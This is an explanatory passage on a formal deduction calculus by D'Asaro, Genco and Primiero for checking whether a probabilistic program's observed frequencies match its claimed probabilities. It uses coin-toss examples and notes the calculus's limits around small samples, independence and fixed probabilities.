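Engineers who combine many measured probabilities may want a computer-checkable record of each step. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) provides a formal system for this. The system's statements attach a probability or frequency to a program's output, and its rules determine which statements follow from others.

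For a program that simulates a coin, the system distinguishes three kinds of statement:

- The assumed distribution gives heads a probability of 0.5.
- In 100 runs, the expected share of heads is 0.5.
- In 100 runs, the program produced heads 30 times.

Another rule lets the user conclude that the program is trustworthy if the observed frequency is close enough to the claimed probability. How close depends on the sample size and on an error rate the user chooses, as in an ordinary hypothesis test. A fair coin gives 30 or fewer heads in 100 tosses only about four times in 100,000, so this program is not trustworthy as a fair coin. It would be trustworthy as a coin that lands heads 35% of the time, because 30 heads is only about one standard deviation below the expected 35.

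The calculus extends this test with rules for combining results. If another 100 runs produce 50 heads, a rule merges the two samples into 80 heads in 200 runs. Other rules cover outputs joined by "and" or "or", and D'Asaro and colleagues study which steps preserve trustworthiness. A computer can therefore check that a long argument about a program's outputs keeps assumed probabilities separate from observed frequencies.

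"Trustworthy" here means only that the data passed the test, which is easy with a small sample. Three heads in ten tosses is the same 30%, but a fair coin gives three or fewer heads about 17% of the time, so an ordinary test with a 5% error rate would not reject the claim that the coin is fair. A program could therefore count as trustworthy after ten runs but no longer count as trustworthy after a hundred.

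The system also assumes that different processes are independent. An engineer who used it to combine the two safeguards would again get 0.0006, and every step of the derivation could be correct even if the same inputs defeat both safeguards. The claimed probabilities are fixed as well, so a derivation based on last month's runs does not cover a program that has changed since.

*A Typed Lambda-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (Genco and Primiero, 2023) presents a related system that represents the programs themselves and runs them to obtain a description of their behaviour. The earlier calculus can treat a program as a black box, but someone has to supply at least a partial description of how likely its outputs are.
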